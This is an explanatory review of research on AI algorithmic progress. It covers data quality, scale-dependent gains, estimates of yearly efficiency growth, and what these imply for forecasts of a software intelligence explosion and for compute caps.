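Better training data could also explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages, but now they use heavily filtered and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

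In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Because loss is not comparable across collections, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

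At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0× gain and the newer recipes gave 3.7×. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because a model effect and a data effect, added together, explain 88 percent of the variation in scores. But they also measured the combined gain at 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is much less than the 44× from multiplying the two separate gains. The MIT ablations showed a similar shortfall.

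This experiment does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because it leaves out both of their large changes. All the recipes are transformers, and Patel and Han looked for the best balance of parameters and data for each. They show that data mattered more than the remaining changes to the model, at least in small models.

Data quality may matter less in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and is hurt more by running out of it. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering data helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. If so, the 12.0× gain shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's gain grows.

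Byrnes keeps data separate from learning algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that changes to the algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer, have made training less than 10 times as efficient. His example is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the original cost. He suggests this reduction might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from data. These factors are only a rough consistency check.

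Better training data probably can't explain much of the 22,000×, though. Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on standard text collections, and Byrnes argues that better data barely reduces this error, even if it greatly improves performance on useful tasks. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection, better tokenizers and many small innovations as possible sources of their remaining gap, but they don't claim that data selection fills it.

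A commenter under Byrnes's essay objected that the MIT team had tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others. One of the study's authors replied that it covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023, and that newer optimizers, reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts were important but outside its scope.

### Current estimates of yearly progress

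The study also leaves out post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run.

It is unclear whether these gains grow with scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it can't start until the model sometimes gets them right, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Forethought considers scale dependence likely for these reasons but finds no conclusive evidence of it.

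In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares several estimates of yearly progress, including 2025 estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds the two experimental studies. The MIT rate is the revised total of 3,360× spread over 11 years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | recipes and data, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
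| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | – | pretraining, at the compute of leading models |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | pretraining |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× | mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | mostly pretraining |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | all training, including post-training |
| Scher's best guess | 20× | 2–200× | mostly pretraining |

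The ranges are not all defined the same way. For example, Anson Ho's is an 80 percent interval based on judgment, while Patel and Han's is one standard deviation and leaves out most of the uncertainty from tuning.

The lowest estimates come from controlled experiments and the highest from comparisons of released models. Part of the difference is real, since released models also benefit from post-training, proprietary data and synthetic text written by stronger models. The rate also depends on the baseline. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern MoE design with more compute each year. This developer's efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to a dense transformer, because they assume that MoE's advantage over the dense transformer stays at 2×.

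Anson Ho is also uneasy about his own estimate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's training would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thinks scale dependence and better data each explain part of this mismatch, but he is not sure they explain all of it.

Some progress does not depend on growing compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Anson Ho estimates from such comparisons that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year. He also observes that models kept improving over the year before his review, even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

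## What follows for AI that improves itself on fixed hardware

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, measured progress is about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, but zero relative to dense transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers could be certain to measure exponential growth relative to an old algorithm and still have no guarantee of progress relative to current models.

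This matters a great deal for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress keeps accelerating on roughly fixed hardware. Fixed hardware would end the growth in training compute that produced the 63 percent.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which leads to still better software. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to software R&D (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

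In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to software efficiency. If R is cumulative research, efficiency is proportional to R^r, so

dR/dt ∝ R^r

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so an explosion requires r to be above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time, so the model must break down at some point. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 8 percent longer and progress slows.

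Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the past logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold, r is ln 3/ln 2.4, or about 1.25. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) lists published central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, so a modest correction could change the forecast.

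### Why the usual estimate may be too high

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains the objection with invented numbers. In his example, mixture of experts gives a gain of only 1.1× when researchers discover it, but the gain rises to 4× after training runs grow a thousandfold. Someone looking back would record a 4× algorithmic gain and compare it with the growth in research. But most of that gain came from the extra compute, and on fixed hardware it would have stayed at 1.1×. The usual estimate of r therefore includes growth that a software intelligence explosion could not reproduce.

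Forethought's calculation from the first version of the MIT study suggests that this error could be large. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 when compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the growth in research inputs is unchanged, the slower rate would cut an r of 1.2 to about 0.6. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the transformer. The other changes in the study give about 2.5×, or one doubling in roughly six years. The rate of progress on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on whether automated researchers could find another change as valuable as the transformer.

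In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho makes one correction that raises estimates of r and another that lowers them. Earlier estimates assumed that efficiency grows 3× a year, while his best guess is 10×. He thinks this raises r several-fold, although the change from 3× to 10× only about doubles it when growth is measured in logarithms. The second correction is for a missing source of progress. In existing models, progress comes from research effort, sometimes together with the compute used for experiments, and he knows of none that counts the growth of training runs.

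Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find designs that scale much better than the transformer, or many improvements that work at any scale. He suspects that both are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he admits that this may not hold for AI systems far more capable than people. Progress might also come from better data, such as better environments for reinforcement learning, without larger training runs. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent.

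James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's notes in August 2026, argues that scale dependence can raise or lower the expected speed of an explosion. It lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, which is a reason to expect a slower explosion. But it also makes the past a worse guide. Tillman pictures separate pools of possible algorithms that become available as compute grows. In an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI might find many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. He compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet lets people do many calculations that no other primate can.

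Tillman's argument for a higher estimate is weaker than his argument for a lower one. Its only support for expecting the new pools to be richer than the old ones is analogy, and it applies mainly if compute grows a lot before the explosion starts. Greater uncertainty about r should also raise the estimated probability of an explosion only for someone who had thought one unlikely, while someone who was confident that r is well above 1 should become less confident.

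### Comparing each model with the last one

Davidson, Tillman's colleague at Forethought, agrees that scale dependence lowers r but thinks the correction is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure progress by comparing each new model with the previous one. In another hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company's scaling curve shows the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is about 3.3×.

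To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 algorithms need to match it. In Davidson's example, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

Comparing successive models removes the largest part of the error, because both models already include the older innovations. A developer who trained the same design every year would measure no progress, since last year's scaling curve would predict this year's result. The comparison counts only changes from the past year, and only one year of growth in training compute has enlarged their benefit.

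The remaining error can still matter when r is close to 1. On a log scale, a 2.5× gain is about 76 percent of a 3.3× gain. If research inputs grew at the same rate in both calculations, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.91, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Any r above about 1.3 would stay above 1.

Davidson's numbers are invented, but measured scaling trends allow a rough check. The table starts with the same 3.3× gain and tripling of compute, but varies how quickly the benefit of the new algorithms grows with scale.

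| New algorithms scale like | Benefit grows, for 3× compute | Gain at constant compute | An r of 1.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, in two studies | 1.07–1.11× | 3.0–3.1× | 1.1 |
| Davidson's example | 1.33× | 2.5× | 0.91 |
| The transformer, compared with the LSTM | 1.5× | 2.2× | 0.78 |

Each row assumes that one kind of change produces the whole year's gain. If most new ideas scale like mixture of experts, Davidson is right that the correction is small. For the last row to hold, a change as unusual as the switch to transformers would have to happen every year, but Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in architecture between 2012 and 2023.

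Davidson's reply is a weaker defense of published estimates of r that rely on long historical trends, such as Ho and colleagues' 3× a year, because growing compute has much more time over a decade to enlarge the benefit of an old idea. His reply applies better to the 10× yearly gains that AI companies are rumored to see, but he is only guessing how companies calculate those gains.

He asks companies to publish data that would let outsiders judge whether an explosion is likely. His constant-compute calculation needs a scaling curve for last year's algorithms and the performance of this year's algorithms at last year's scale. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and Tillman also discuss the case for making company data public.

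### Simulations that separate capability from efficiency

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects to using a single r because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks.

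For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual growth of 0.92 by research staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithms, to get a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

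Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its uncertainty range. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from historical data. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, while 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest had one.

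That growth rate depends partly on how Tadepalli treats the MIT study. He averages four estimates and gives one-sixth of the weight to the study's scale-independent gains, which grow by only 0.09 a year. Leaving this estimate out would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower it to about 0.1. The 0.09 is probably too low for progress on fixed hardware because it excludes the transformer, which gives a large gain even at constant compute.

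Half of the weight goes to the falling cost of running models, which matters most in Tadepalli's model because automated researchers use compute when they run. The MIT study measures training efficiency, so its results don't carry over directly. But training compute affects running costs, because developers can train a small model for longer to make it as good as a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the compute needed for each run roughly tenfold. If some of the measured fall in running costs came from this trade, it also depended on growing training compute.

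Scale dependence could also lower the capability return, since some of the progress that Tadepalli credits to software may have needed larger training runs. But the capability return has a larger margin for error. With his central values for the other inputs, it would drop below 1 only if software's share of the growth in task length fell from 46 percent to below about 13 percent.

### Compute for training and compute for experiments

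Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that companies use to train models and run experiments. Fixed hardware could hold back progress by limiting both. The benefit of known algorithms stops growing if final training runs can't get larger, and researchers may not discover which new ideas work at scale if they can't run larger experiments.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden treat software progress as the product of research labor and experiment compute, and hold the compute constant while the labor grows. As automated researchers multiplied, each would have less compute. If their number grew a thousandfold and they shared the compute equally, a researcher who could once run an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP could run one of only 10¹⁸ FLOP. They could pool their compute for larger experiments, but then they could test fewer ideas.

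Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would be at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale. On the other hand, training a model on human feedback or teaching it to reason at length might have been wasted effort with GPT-2, but both became very important for later models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may even hurt small models and help large ones.

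Researchers can partly get around this problem by measuring how quickly a method improves with scale, instead of how well it performs at one size. The MIT team used runs far smaller than those of leading companies to find the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers. But this approach fails when an advantage appears only above some threshold, as it did for mixture of experts in Li and colleagues' experiments. Researchers who tested only the smallest models in those experiments would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

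Existing data do not show how well extra research labor can make up for scarce experiment compute. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu that estimated the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, meaning labor can replace compute fairly easily, but about zero when they instead counted experiments at the scale of leading models, meaning labor can't replace compute at all. The scale-dependence findings make the second approach more plausible for major new architectures, but many smaller improvements may not need such large tests.

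### Compute caps and control of algorithms

If progress depends on growing compute, a cap on training runs could remain effective for longer than policymakers assume. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer at the cap could in five years match a model that today requires about 240 times the cap. If efficiency at constant compute instead doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. The 13-month figure comes from much smaller models and mostly reflects the transformer, so it is not a forecast. The difference still shows how much the case for restricting research depends on the rate of progress. Tillman concludes that such restrictions are less necessary when training compute is capped.

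Tillman is more skeptical of plans to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. He argues that larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, and that gain would be hard for researchers to miss.

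Tadepalli, by contrast, suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion could target efficiency. In his model, holding the efficiency return at or below 1 prevents an explosion no matter how fast capability improves, and his central estimate would need to fall by only about 6 percent to reach that threshold. His model assumes fixed compute, so Tillman's objection does not apply to it directly. But because the current rate is uncertain, a regulator could not know whether a 6 percent cut would be enough.

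Scale dependence also affects who benefits from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have been only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360× for leading developers. The smaller figure is below the 32× they attribute to a decade of better hardware. Small developers therefore gain less from a published algorithm than large ones do, and dangerous capabilities may take longer to spread than the headline rate of algorithmic progress suggests. Small developers can still copy capabilities through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute.

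Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, from regulation or from shortages of energy and chips, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Peter Barnett found evidence against a strong version of this view in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

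Barnett's count weights minor and major improvements equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the total efficiency gain would survive a cap. But the transformer supports his point. The 2017 translation run that showed its advantage used only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 4,000 times less than the MIT study's figure for notable models in 2023. A cap at that level would still have allowed its discovery, but would have kept developers from getting most of its later benefit.
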